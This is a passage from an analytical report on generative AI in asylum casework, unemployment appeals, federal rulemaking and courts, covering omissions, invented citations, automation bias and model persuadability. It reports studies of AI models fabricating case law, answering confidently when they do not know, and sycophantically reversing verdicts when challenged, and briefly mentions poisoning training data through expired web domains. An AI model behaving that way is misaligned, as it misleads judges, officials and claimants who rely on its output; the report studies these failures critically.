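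The ministry's totals do not reflect the minutes saved. EIN also reports the group's calculation that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29 per cent. Staffing and the mix of cases may have changed, so these figures do not show that the tools slow officials down, but they do not support the claim that the tools speed up the system either.

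### When an official no longer reads the transcript

The Home Office holds that a summary cannot settle an asylum claim, because officials must still read everything. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Norris (2026) said that officials are "required to read all evidence and case notes" before they decide. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that officials do not have to check the summary against the transcript. Both statements can be true, because an official can read two documents without comparing them.

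Illingworth argues that the time saving undermines the minister's assurance. The pilot measured how long officials spent reviewing transcripts, so a saving of 23 minutes meant 23 minutes less spent on the transcript. Illingworth is probably right about much of the saving, but perhaps not all of it. An official who already knows what a case is about may read faster, and some users described the summary as a refresher, which suggests that it sometimes replaced a second reading rather than the first.

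Suppose a woman says on page 9 of her transcript that the police detained her in March and released her when her uncle paid them. On page 38, answering a question about her brother, she says the police came looking for her again in June. The AI-generated summary includes the arrest, payment and release, but omits the police's return in June. An official who relies on it may conclude that the police lost interest in the woman after March and that she can safely go home. Every sentence in the summary is true and the official made the decision herself, but she did not consider the police's return, which should have decided the case.

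The designers left page references out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said they saved little time as a result. References would make it easier to check what a summary contains, but they would not show the official that it leaves out June. The claimant would notice the gap at once, but Illingworth points out that she can correct only the transcript and never sees the summary.

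The Home Office interviewed 11 users of the summaries to check for over-reliance. None felt that a summary had influenced their decision, but the official in the example would have said the same, so the interviews could have missed over-reliance.

### Targets, turnover and scripts

Working conditions also affect how carefully officials read the transcript. Tuckett's inspection dealt mostly with asylum casework and only briefly with AI, but it describes the conditions in which officials now use the summaries. In July 2025 the ministry raised their productivity targets, although none of its main offices was meeting the target for quality. About 84 per cent of the officials who answered the inspectors' survey believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. Officials under that pressure have good reason to use any time they save to start the next case instead of checking the summary.

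Many officials are also new. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 officials left, an annual rate of 42.2 per cent according to the inspectors. They typically left after about 11 months. In 2023 the ministry quickly recruited more than 800 officials without testing whether they could analyse evidence or write decisions. An inexperienced official probably gains most from a summary, but she has read too few transcripts to guess what it might have left out.

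More than 80 per cent of the officials surveyed found semi-scripted interview guides helpful. Inspectors found signs that officials who followed the guides were not always listening to the claimant. If nobody follows up an unexpected answer, an important detail may never reach the transcript, and any summary of the transcript would then lack it too.

An official who distrusts a summary has less freedom than a judge to spend another hour on the file. At the time of the inspection, 311 officials were on formal plans for poor performance. Many people who deal with agencies also have no lawyer to compare a refusal with the transcript.

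Such conditions also support using the tools, because officials were making serious mistakes without summaries. When the ministry's casework team reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum in 2025, it found that 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision. A decent summary might miss fewer facts than a tired official who skims 50 pages. The pilot did not test this, but the ministry could do so by listing the important facts in a set of transcripts and counting how many of them officials consider with and without a summary.

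### AI-drafted rulings in Nevada

Nevada goes further than the Home Office by having an LLM draft the ruling. When someone appeals a denial of unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee hears the witnesses and issues a written decision within 30 days. Under the new system, a tool built on Google's cloud software processes the hearing transcript and the documents. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) describes it as a retrieval-augmented system that draws on the employment agency's own database. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* first described how the tool recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. The tool also drafts the decision, which the referee has to sign off on.

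The agency has promised that the tool will save a lot of time, but its estimate of how long referees need to check a decision has changed. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), an official said that the tool writes a decision in two minutes and that the referee can check it in three to five. In early 2026 the agency allowed 10 to 30 minutes for the check, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Without AI, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool may save a great deal of time in complicated appeals but none in the simplest ones.

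Complicated appeals are also the hardest to check quickly. Some hearings last five hours, which at ordinary speaking speed is about 45,000 words and takes roughly three hours to read. A referee who checks the draft in five minutes, or even thirty, is comparing most of it with her memory of the hearing. The official told Route Fifty that this works because the referees were at the hearing and "know what they're looking for". That may be true the next morning, but it is less likely after two weeks of other hearings.

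The tool also judges credibility, a task that its defenders usually reserve for people. Klapper, in *How Large Language Models Work*, a training page for administrative law judges, recommends AI for summarising records and warns against using it for anything that requires judging credibility. Nevada's employment agency, DETR, makes a similar distinction in *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, where it claims that the tool frees referees to assess witnesses. But suppose the employer testifies that a worker quit, and the worker testifies that the manager fired him. The tool can recommend an outcome only if it accepts one account or finds that the dispute doesn't affect the result. If it accepts the employer's account, the referee reads an argument for disbelieving the worker before she has written down her own assessment of him.

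Under Nevada's contract with Google, the tool's decisions had to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. At that rate, referees would have to catch 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. The agency wanted a somewhat higher rate and tested the tool on old appeals. In some of these tests, the tool cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. The agency's director said both faults had been fixed, and that teaching the tool to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected.

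The agency's earlier claims of success are hard to believe. The award entry reported in 2025 that the tool had cut the time to a decision by up to 75 per cent, without saying how anyone had measured this. It also cited Department of Justice benchmarks for timeliness, although the Department of Labor sets the federal standards for unemployment appeals. The official who spoke to Route Fifty credited the project with nearly clearing the backlog. Yet in early 2026, after the backlog had subsided, the Nevada Independent reported that low accuracy had delayed the tool and that the agency planned to start using it in the coming weeks.

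*Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in the same outlet, describes the tool as rolled out and criticises the fact that claimants cannot opt out. The promised 75 per cent is unconfirmed until the agency publishes results from live appeals.

### AI-drafted transport rules

Officials apply a regulation to everyone it covers, so a mistake in it can affect thousands of later decisions in individual cases. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule with a preamble that explains it, invite public comments, and then issue a final version.

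In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with its version of Gemini, Google's LLM. The department had demonstrated the idea to more than 100 employees the month before. The presenter entered keywords for a topic an audience member had suggested, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part that people have to obey.

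Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to the meeting notes. The presenter had estimated that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and one employee understood that staff would proofread the rest. The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it.

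The 20 minutes cover only the writing. Officials first have to work out what a rule about, say, pipeline pressure should require, what it would cost and whether the statute allows it. Gemini can write a preamble that reads as if somebody had done this analysis. A proofreader can catch a false citation, but will have trouble noticing that nobody did the analysis. The department also has fewer people who might notice. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

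An agency uses a rule's preamble to give the reasons that a court may later examine, but one staff member recalled the presenter dismissing most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in July that people feared AI would make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026) reported that by August former federal officials were warning that courts might overturn rules made with AI.

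Companies, unions and campaigners can read a proposed rule and object before it takes effect, a protection that an asylum summary lacks. But Zerzan also told the meeting that the department was "flooding the zone", and the more rules it proposes at once, the less attention outsiders will give each one.

### The rules agencies set for themselves

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum that ProPublica describes as a call to accelerate the government's use of AI. The memorandum also sets conditions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and offer remedies or appeals to the people affected. Agencies had a year to meet these conditions or stop using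 the system, unless they granted themselves a waiver.

It is unclear whether a summary would count as a "principal basis" for a decision. An American agency with a tool like the Home Office's could argue that the summary does not, because officials must read the whole file. But if officials do not read the file in practice, the summary may be the main basis for many decisions, and the safeguards would still not apply.

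Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions avoids part of this problem by covering systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. Before a federal department uses a system, it must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels based on its likely effects, and it must publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. A tool like Nevada's would fall under the directive because it recommends an outcome. But, as with any promise of a human in the loop, the person making the final decision could spend five minutes on a draft or three hours on the transcript.

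Britain published a playbook for using AI in government in February 2025 and has a public register of the algorithms that departments use. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office admitted it had not applied the playbook to its two asylum tools and cited their pilots as the explanation. Both tools went to all officials after the playbook came out. The Home Office has not put either tool on the register. It told the Open Rights Group's investigators that development began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively. The courts service and the prosecution service, among others, have already registered their summarising tools.

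The Home Office says it has assessed the tools' effects on equality. In April 2026 a Home Office minister would not confirm, in another written answer, that the ministry would publish its data protection assessments (Tapp, 2026, *Asylum*). By October it had released them only in redacted form. A legal opinion for the Open Rights Group concluded that the ministry is probably acting unlawfully by failing to follow the playbook and meet its other obligations, but no court has yet ruled on that argument.

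Evidence of compliance in the United States is more limited. The Vanguard USA's *DOT AI screens research grants for China, Russia links*, which retells an October 2026 Nextgov report, describes an AI tool that the Department of Transportation uses to investigate researchers before awarding them grants. The tool is missing from the department's latest public inventory of its AI, and outsiders learned of it from an official's remarks at a conference instead. The department may have started using the tool after compiling the inventory, and the article does not establish that the tool is generative.

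Under all these rules, the agency that wants to use a tool usually also decides whether the tool complies. An outside check may be coming in Britain. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the borders inspectorate has asked the Open Rights Group for more information while it plans next year's inspections. The inspectorate has not confirmed it will examine the tools, but it pointed to its earlier finding that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of them varied. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations. These would be more useful than the pilot if they compared unchecked summaries with the full transcripts and examined what officials did when the two differed.

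## What errors does machine-produced legal reasoning contain?

The table lists the main errors in machine-written legal text, from the easiest to see to the hardest. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but the Home Office's specialists had to go back to the interview transcript to find out that a summary omitted a fact. The table's examples come from the warehouse worker's appeal, which depends on whether he can do "substantial work".

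| Error | Example | What the reviewer must open or reread |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case | The draft relies on *Harlan v Benefits Board*, which no court ever decided | A legal database, to look up the name |
| A real case with an invented quotation | The draft quotes a real judgment as holding that "desk work is always substantial" | The judgment, to search for the words |
| A real case that does not support the point | The draft cites a ruling on full-time desk work, but the worker can manage three hours a day | The whole judgment, including its facts |
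| An omitted fact or authority | The draft leaves out the July hospital letter, or a later ruling that changed the test | The entire file, and a fresh search of the law |
| A slanted framing | In the draft, the agency's doctor "found" and the worker's doctor "claimed" | The evidence on both sides |
| A conclusion that changes with the wording of the question | The model answers yes when asked if three hours is "substantial", and yes again when asked if it is "insubstantial" | Neither the draft nor the file reveals it, so the reviewer must ask again in other words |

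Software that corrects citations can leave errors behind. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in one brief that were misrepresented or missing from the cited rulings. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had caught other false quotations in an earlier draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

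Models can also invent things that no case-law database covers. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court's order that contained made-up statutory text and declarations by people who did not exist. The reviewer has to open the court's own file to catch a fictitious witness.

A quotation can be accurate word for word and still mislead. Linna and Linna point to the difference between the *ratio decidendi*, the reasoning on which a decision rests, and *obiter dicta*, remarks the court made in passing. In common-law systems, only the *ratio* binds later courts. If a draft quotes a passing remark as though it were the rule, a text search will confirm the quotation without revealing the error. The reviewer has to read enough of the judgment to see what the court had to decide.

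Some omissions occur because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Debevoise's *Which OpenAI Model for Legal Work?* (2025) put the limit for GPT-5's main version at about 190 pages and warned that the system may reject a longer input or drop its earliest content. Very large inputs may reduce precision even when they fit. The law firm suggested splitting documents into pieces of 30 to 50 pages, but then a fact on page 9 and a related fact on page 38 may end up in separate pieces.

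The person asking can slant the output, as when Judge Rodriguez requested evidence that a law had limited speech and got ten pages of it. Outsiders can also slant it. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* reports a panellist's warning, based on work by Google researchers, that someone can plant a false fact in a model's training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains.

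The sensitivity to wording that both Purushothama and colleagues and Grimmelmann and colleagues found also affects single queries, such as Judge Newsom's. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, uses his opinions as case studies. Changing the model can matter too, and Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, even calls the choice of model an exercise of legal judgment.

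### How often the errors occur

The largest collections of errors come from documents that parties filed in court. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors. Fifty-three per cent were invented citations, 26 per cent misrepresented a real case, and 20 per cent were false quotations. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports similar proportions in Damien Charlotin's database, with about 1,500 invented authorities, 750 misrepresentations and 500 false quotations. The database also has more than 30 instances of outdated advice and more than 15 of repealed law.

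These counts include only errors that somebody caught, so we cannot tell from them how often a tool errs. They also miss some kinds of error almost entirely. LawDistrict's three categories add up to 99 per cent, which leaves almost no room for omissions or slanted framing. Both surely occur in briefs, but an opponent who notices an omission argues the missing point, and no judge writes an order about it.

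To calculate a tool's error rate, testers must know how many answers it gave. The best-known figures for specialist legal tools are out of date. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. Vendors have had time to change their models and search methods since then, but nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for the 2026 versions that courts would now be buying.

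Vendors' marketing is a poor guide to how often legal AI tools hallucinate. According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin followed what the main vendors had written about hallucinations and concluded that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly. His database suggests that specialist tools are more reliable than general chatbots, though not immune. This is weak evidence, because the buyers of specialist tools are mostly law firms, which may also check the output more.

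Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5* reported that GPT-5, a general model, came first among more than 60 models on a legal benchmark run by the testing company Vals AI, but a judge cannot tell from a ranking how many sentences in a draft are false. AA-Omniscience, a general benchmark, takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. In 2026 the rate was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 48 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 86 per cent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 therefore usually gives an answer when it does not know the correct one, although 86 per cent is not the share of all its answers that are false.

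The Home Office's asylum summaries provide two of the few error rates measured in real decision-making. In the pilot, specialists removed 9 per cent of the summaries. Once the tool was in full use, they checked 203 summaries under different criteria and confirmed failures in about 15 per cent.

### Fewer reported cases

In October 2026 Law360 reported a legal scholar's finding that the worldwide number of court cases with AI-generated errors had dropped in the second quarter of the year and again in the third (Keckley, 2026).

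Until then most reports had described a steep rise. Currier (2026), in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, quotes NPR's report that Charlotin still saw the rate increasing in April. Legal Reader puts his United States count at 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. These figures are consistent with a fall from April onwards if the first quarter was the peak. That quarter did have many cases, with UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) counting more than 225 in American federal courts alone.

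Part of the fall may come from delays in counting. Charlotin's database relies on volunteers to send in cases, and any count of this kind can take months to include a ruling, which makes the totals for recent quarters too low at first. If the new research has the same delay, it could explain much of the fall in the third quarter, which had ended less than a month before the report, but less of the fall in the second. Judges may also have stopped writing about invented citations now that they are no longer news, or court staff may reject the filings before a judge sees them.

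Fear of punishment is another possible explanation. LawDistrict puts recorded fines and similar penalties at more than $1.15 million, and a lawyer who reads about them has good reason to check citations. But 60 per cent of the American cases involved people who represented themselves, and they are less likely to follow such news.

Better chatbots could have reduced errors among both lawyers and self-represented people. The filers in Charlotin's database mostly used mainstream chatbots, particularly ChatGPT, and a chatbot that searches the web before it answers will invent fewer cases. People do not seem to have stopped using AI, since more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County showed signs of it. Improved tools therefore probably explain much of the fall in errors. Separate figures for lawyers and self-represented people would test this, because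 if the fall was mainly among lawyers, punishment would be the more likely cause.

Even if these explanations are right, filings may still omit as many facts and misread as many judgments as before. The total would fall if there were fewer invented cases but just as many misrepresentations.

### Why better models leave harder errors

Developers can most easily remove the errors that software can detect. A program can look up every case name in a database and compare every quotation with the judgment, and developers can use the results to train the model or to block a faulty draft. It takes a reader with legal knowledge to tell whether a judgment supports a point. Whether a summary leaves out something important depends on what the case is about, and lawyers may disagree about it. Developers therefore have much less data for training a model to avoid these last two kinds of error.

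With a better model, reviewers may miss fewer errors but a larger share of them. Suppose 100 drafts contain 20 invented cases and 10 serious omissions, and reviewers catch 19 of the invented cases but only two of the omissions. They miss nine of the 30 errors. A better model produces two invented cases and five omissions in the next 100 drafts, and reviewers catch both invented cases and one omission. The new drafts are safer because reviewers miss only four errors, but that is more than half of the seven, compared with less than a third before. A reviewer who checks only citations would find two errors in the new drafts and might conclude that the other 98 drafts were sound.

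These numbers are invented, and nobody has yet tracked the mix of errors in the same legal task across several generations of models. A Polish experiment does show that a judgment's appearance reveals little about its quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The most advanced models, notably GPT-4.1, wrote judgments that at first glance resembled authentic ones in format and tone, but the judges on the examining committee concluded that the work would be "disqualified outright" in real conditions. Another LLM's marks for the same papers differed substantially from the committee's, so it could not replace the human examiners. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a current one might well pass.

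### Models in the judge's seat

Some errors appear only when someone changes one feature of a case and gives it to the model again. Researchers have run this test on both models and human judges, using the same cases.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 American federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The file portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The human judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students behaved much like the model. *AI Judges Follow The Law, Human Judges Follow Their Hearts, Study Reveals* (Best of AI, 2025) reports that GPT-4o followed precedent over 90 per cent of the time and students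 85 per cent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o act more like a human judge, but none worked.

A later experiment asked two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to decide which state's law applied to a car accident that involved several states. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, whereas human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The study counted any departure from the law as an error, even when a flexible legal standard might have allowed the judge discretion.

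Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found similar rigidity on a larger scale. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models followed the rules more strictly than the people did, and their decisions varied less.

Whether this rigidity is an error depends on the case. Suppose the worker files his appeal two days late because he was in hospital, and the law allows the judge to excuse a delay when that would be fair. A draft dismissing the appeal may correctly state the deadline, the dates and the judge's power to excuse the delay, so a citation check would find nothing wrong. The judge has to reread the facts with that power in mind to notice that the worker deserves the exception.

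Human flexibility also has drawbacks, because a likeable defendant may get a better result than an unlikeable one who did the same thing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases, and the models' sentences varied significantly less. But a model can be consistently too harsh. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, which is a sensible benchmark but isn't necessarily the right sentence.

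The models look much less steady on questions that divide judges. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates, and each wrote several arguments for both sides of every case. The researchers gave 20 set-ups of judge models the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocate models, and asked who should win.

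Sides were assigned at random, so if only the merits counted, any two advocates should each have won about half their contests against each other. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from that half, |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins in *n* contests. If one advocate wins 75 per cent of the time, the score is 0.25. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58 and about 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge model.

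The researchers also reversed the order of the arguments and, in a separate test, gave the judge model only an argument against its own earlier answer.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate's wins in the most lopsided pairing | Outcome changed when the order was reversed | Answer changed after one opposing argument | Same, with its earlier answer also shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
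| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The first column can make a model look hard to sway when it is choosing almost at random. GPT-5 nano, in the bottom row, changed its verdict in 58 per cent of cases when the arguments swapped places. It seems to have been bad at telling a strong argument from a weak one, which let weak advocates win more often.

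Some changes of outcome may have been random rather than caused by the order of the arguments. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92 per cent of the time. Two identical runs at that rate would disagree in roughly 8 to 15 per cent of cases, so the 11 per cent in the table could be due to chance. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives only 3 to 6 per cent, well below the 18 per cent in the table. Whether order or chance changed the outcome matters to a developer who wants to fix the fault, but hardly to a litigant who loses a case that another run would have decided the other way.

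A judge should be open to good arguments, so a score of zero would not be ideal. Suttle and Lillis found some sign that legal content mattered. In all eight match-ups, an advocate model given the arguments from the real case did slightly better than the same model without them. But two law graduates who compared the written arguments did not rate GPT-4o's as the weakest, although they persuaded the judge models least. The judge models were apparently responding in part to something the graduates did not value, though the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs. No human judges took part in the contest, so the study cannot show whether models are easier to sway than people.

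The large commercial models in the study resisted a one-sided argument far better than most of the smaller ones. The newest judge model tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and newer models may do better still.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 per cent of trials when it received only the opposing argument, but in 55 per cent when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can result from training models to be helpful. A judge who doubts a chatbot's draft and argues the other side may therefore get agreement that is weak evidence of who is right. She would learn more by putting both sides' arguments into a new conversation, then doing the same with the order reversed.

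## Why do people miss errors when they review a machine's draft?

An invented case is about the easiest error to detect in a draft, yet judges have issued rulings that relied on one. Court documents from these episodes often show who could have caught the error, and sometimes why they did not.

### Rulings that went out wrong

In June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of errors. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, repeated the list in a letter asking Neals for an explanation. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that were not in the sources it cited. It also misquoted earlier rulings and listed motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them.

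Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research. His chambers prohibited this, but until then he had told staff only orally. Drafts normally go through several levels of review, and clerks run a citation-checking program and verify its results, but Neals wrote that his chambers had released an early draft before it had gone through this review.

Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, gave a similar account of a restraining order he issued that July. Bloomberg Law reports that the order referred to parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the court's file. Wingate (2025) wrote that his chambers had then posted an early draft instead of the final one.

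The two judges wrote a day apart, and both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." Neither judge explains how an unreviewed draft got out, or whether he had read it himself. If their accounts are right, nobody had reviewed these drafts, so the two episodes are evidence of a weak procedure for releasing opinions but show very little about how well people review.

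Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. The printouts would expose an invented case, but the second clerk has to check the court's own file to catch an allegation that nobody made.

In a Quebec case, an arbitrator (a private judge whom the parties appoint) used AI and was the only person in a position to check its output. He dismissed a claim for millions against a public health institution. The claimants then showed that many of the rulings and legal sources in his reasons did not exist (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The province's Superior Court set the award aside in April 2026. According to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), the court found that the false references were central to the arbitrator's reasoning. An arbitrator who works alone has no clerk to read the draft,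 and the parties see only the final version.

Elsewhere, judges signed text that a lawyer had written for them, a common practice in busy trial courts. A Georgia judge refused to reopen a divorce in an order that relied on two fictitious cases. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) wrote for the appeals court that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order, and that she had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The court did not determine who or what had put them into the order, but it suspected generative AI, partly because 11 of the 15 citations in the lawyer's brief on appeal were also invented or irrelevant. It set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500.

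In a California dispute over visits to a dog called Kyra, a nonexistent ruling called *Marriage of Twigg* ended up in a signed court order. The appeals court's opinion in *Campos v. Munoz*, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, describes how this happened. A friend sent the dog's owner, Munoz, a Reddit article in which a pet blogger described *Twigg* as a landmark. Munoz cited it in a sworn declaration. Her lawyer, a cousin who worked for free, also relied on it and added a second false case. After the hearing, the court told the lawyer for the losing side, Torres, to write up the order. She included both cases, and a court commissioner signed it.

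Torres's lawyer had a strong reason to look the cases up, because they were the only authorities for the ruling against her client, but she did not challenge them until the appeal. Munoz's lawyer first insisted that *Twigg* was real and supplied more false details about it. She later said she had found it in the court's official record and assumed somebody had already checked it. Mixon (2026) calls this "citation laundering", because each document a false case passes through makes it look more genuine. The appeals court held that relying on fictional cases is an abuse of discretion, but it left the order in place because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it without objecting. It appeared to the court that AI had generated the second case, but nobody established who or what invented *Twigg*.

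A warning doesn't always help either. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a mother had asked for a restraining order to protect her son from his father. The father's closing brief cited a fictitious case and misstated the legal definition of abuse by treating one of four alternative forms as a requirement. The mother's lawyer promptly told the trial judge about both errors. The judge then ruled for the father in a passage copied from his brief, which included the fictitious case. The copy kept a missing space after a section symbol, but it replaced "Bethany" with "Mother" and dropped the word "objectively", so somebody had read the passage closely enough to edit it. The appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case to a new judge. Its opinion does not attribute the fictitious case to AI, but the trial judge was in the same position as anyone who receives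 a finished draft.

In all these cases, a party or its lawyer found the error, but only the mother's lawyer in *Contreras* pointed it out before the judge ruled. Anyone can look up a case name, so these are the errors that losing parties can find most easily.

### Automation bias and rare failures

In a Senate Judiciary Committee statement, Grassley warned against "laziness, apathy or overreliance on artificial assistance". Laziness may explain some of these rulings, but experiments have found that conscientious people also check automated output badly.

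Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish two kinds of mistake. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, with students in a simplified flight simulator. Some students had only gauges. Others also had an aid that told them when something needed attention. They knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid noticed about 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

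Professional pilots did no better in an earlier simulator study by the same group. They shut down an engine after a warning message indicated a fire, even though the other instruments showed that the engine was normal. Many later remembered seeing other signs of a fire that had never appeared. Such false memories are one reason to doubt interviews like those in the Home Office's trial, where officials said that no summary had influenced their decisions.

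An omission error is easy to make with legal software. A clerk runs a draft through a citation checker, gets no warnings, assumes the whole draft is fine, and moves on. The checker may have worked perfectly, but it checked only the citations, not whether the warehouse worker's appeal was missing a hospital letter.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch for the machine's failures. She wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The operator also gets less practice at the task, and so is less able to take over when the machine fails.

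Reading a ruling takes more thought than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply, but the effect of rare failure probably does. A reviewer who reads ten drafts a day from a tool that gets one in 100 wrong will find an error about every two weeks, if she catches them all. On the other days she finds nothing, and she has a queue of people waiting. In *Don't sign blind*, Barmann (2026), a supervising judge in California, recalls that trial courts assumed for decades that the cases lawyers cited existed. Making that assumption was a sensible way to save time while it was nearly always true. The judges in Georgia and California may have kept making it after it became unsafe.

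### Anchoring on a machine's answer

Reviewers who notice a fault may still correct it too little. *Stuck on Suggestions*, by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), measured this in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then estimated it again two weeks later when they could also see an AI's figure. They had a time limit on half the images.

Researchers usually measure how much advice influences a person as (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*), where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final answer. A score of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. An official who first rated a disability at 40 per cent, but settled on 25 after reading a draft that gave 20, moved 15 of the 20 points towards the draft's figure, for a score of 0.75.

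Moving halfway towards advice is sensible if the advice is independent and about as good as one's own estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30 per cent of the way on average, and a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk moved 54 per cent. The pathologists gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first estimate, and their overall accuracy improved.

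Pathologists who had been right on their own also changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong figure from the AI, at a rate of about 7 per cent. Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, which the study could not measure because nobody repeated the task without AI. Time pressure did not make these changes more common, but it made pathologists rely more on the AI, and the wrong answers they changed to were further from the truth. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Participants who felt most confident while using it tended to rely on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in a draft she has just approved is poor evidence that she checked it.

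An official with a target to meet is in a similar position to the pathologist with a time limit, but a number is easier to adjust than a draft. The official can see the gap between a draft's figure of 20 per cent and her own estimate of 40. But if the draft organises the whole case around whether the worker attended his appointments, she may correct several sentences without asking whether attendance matters.

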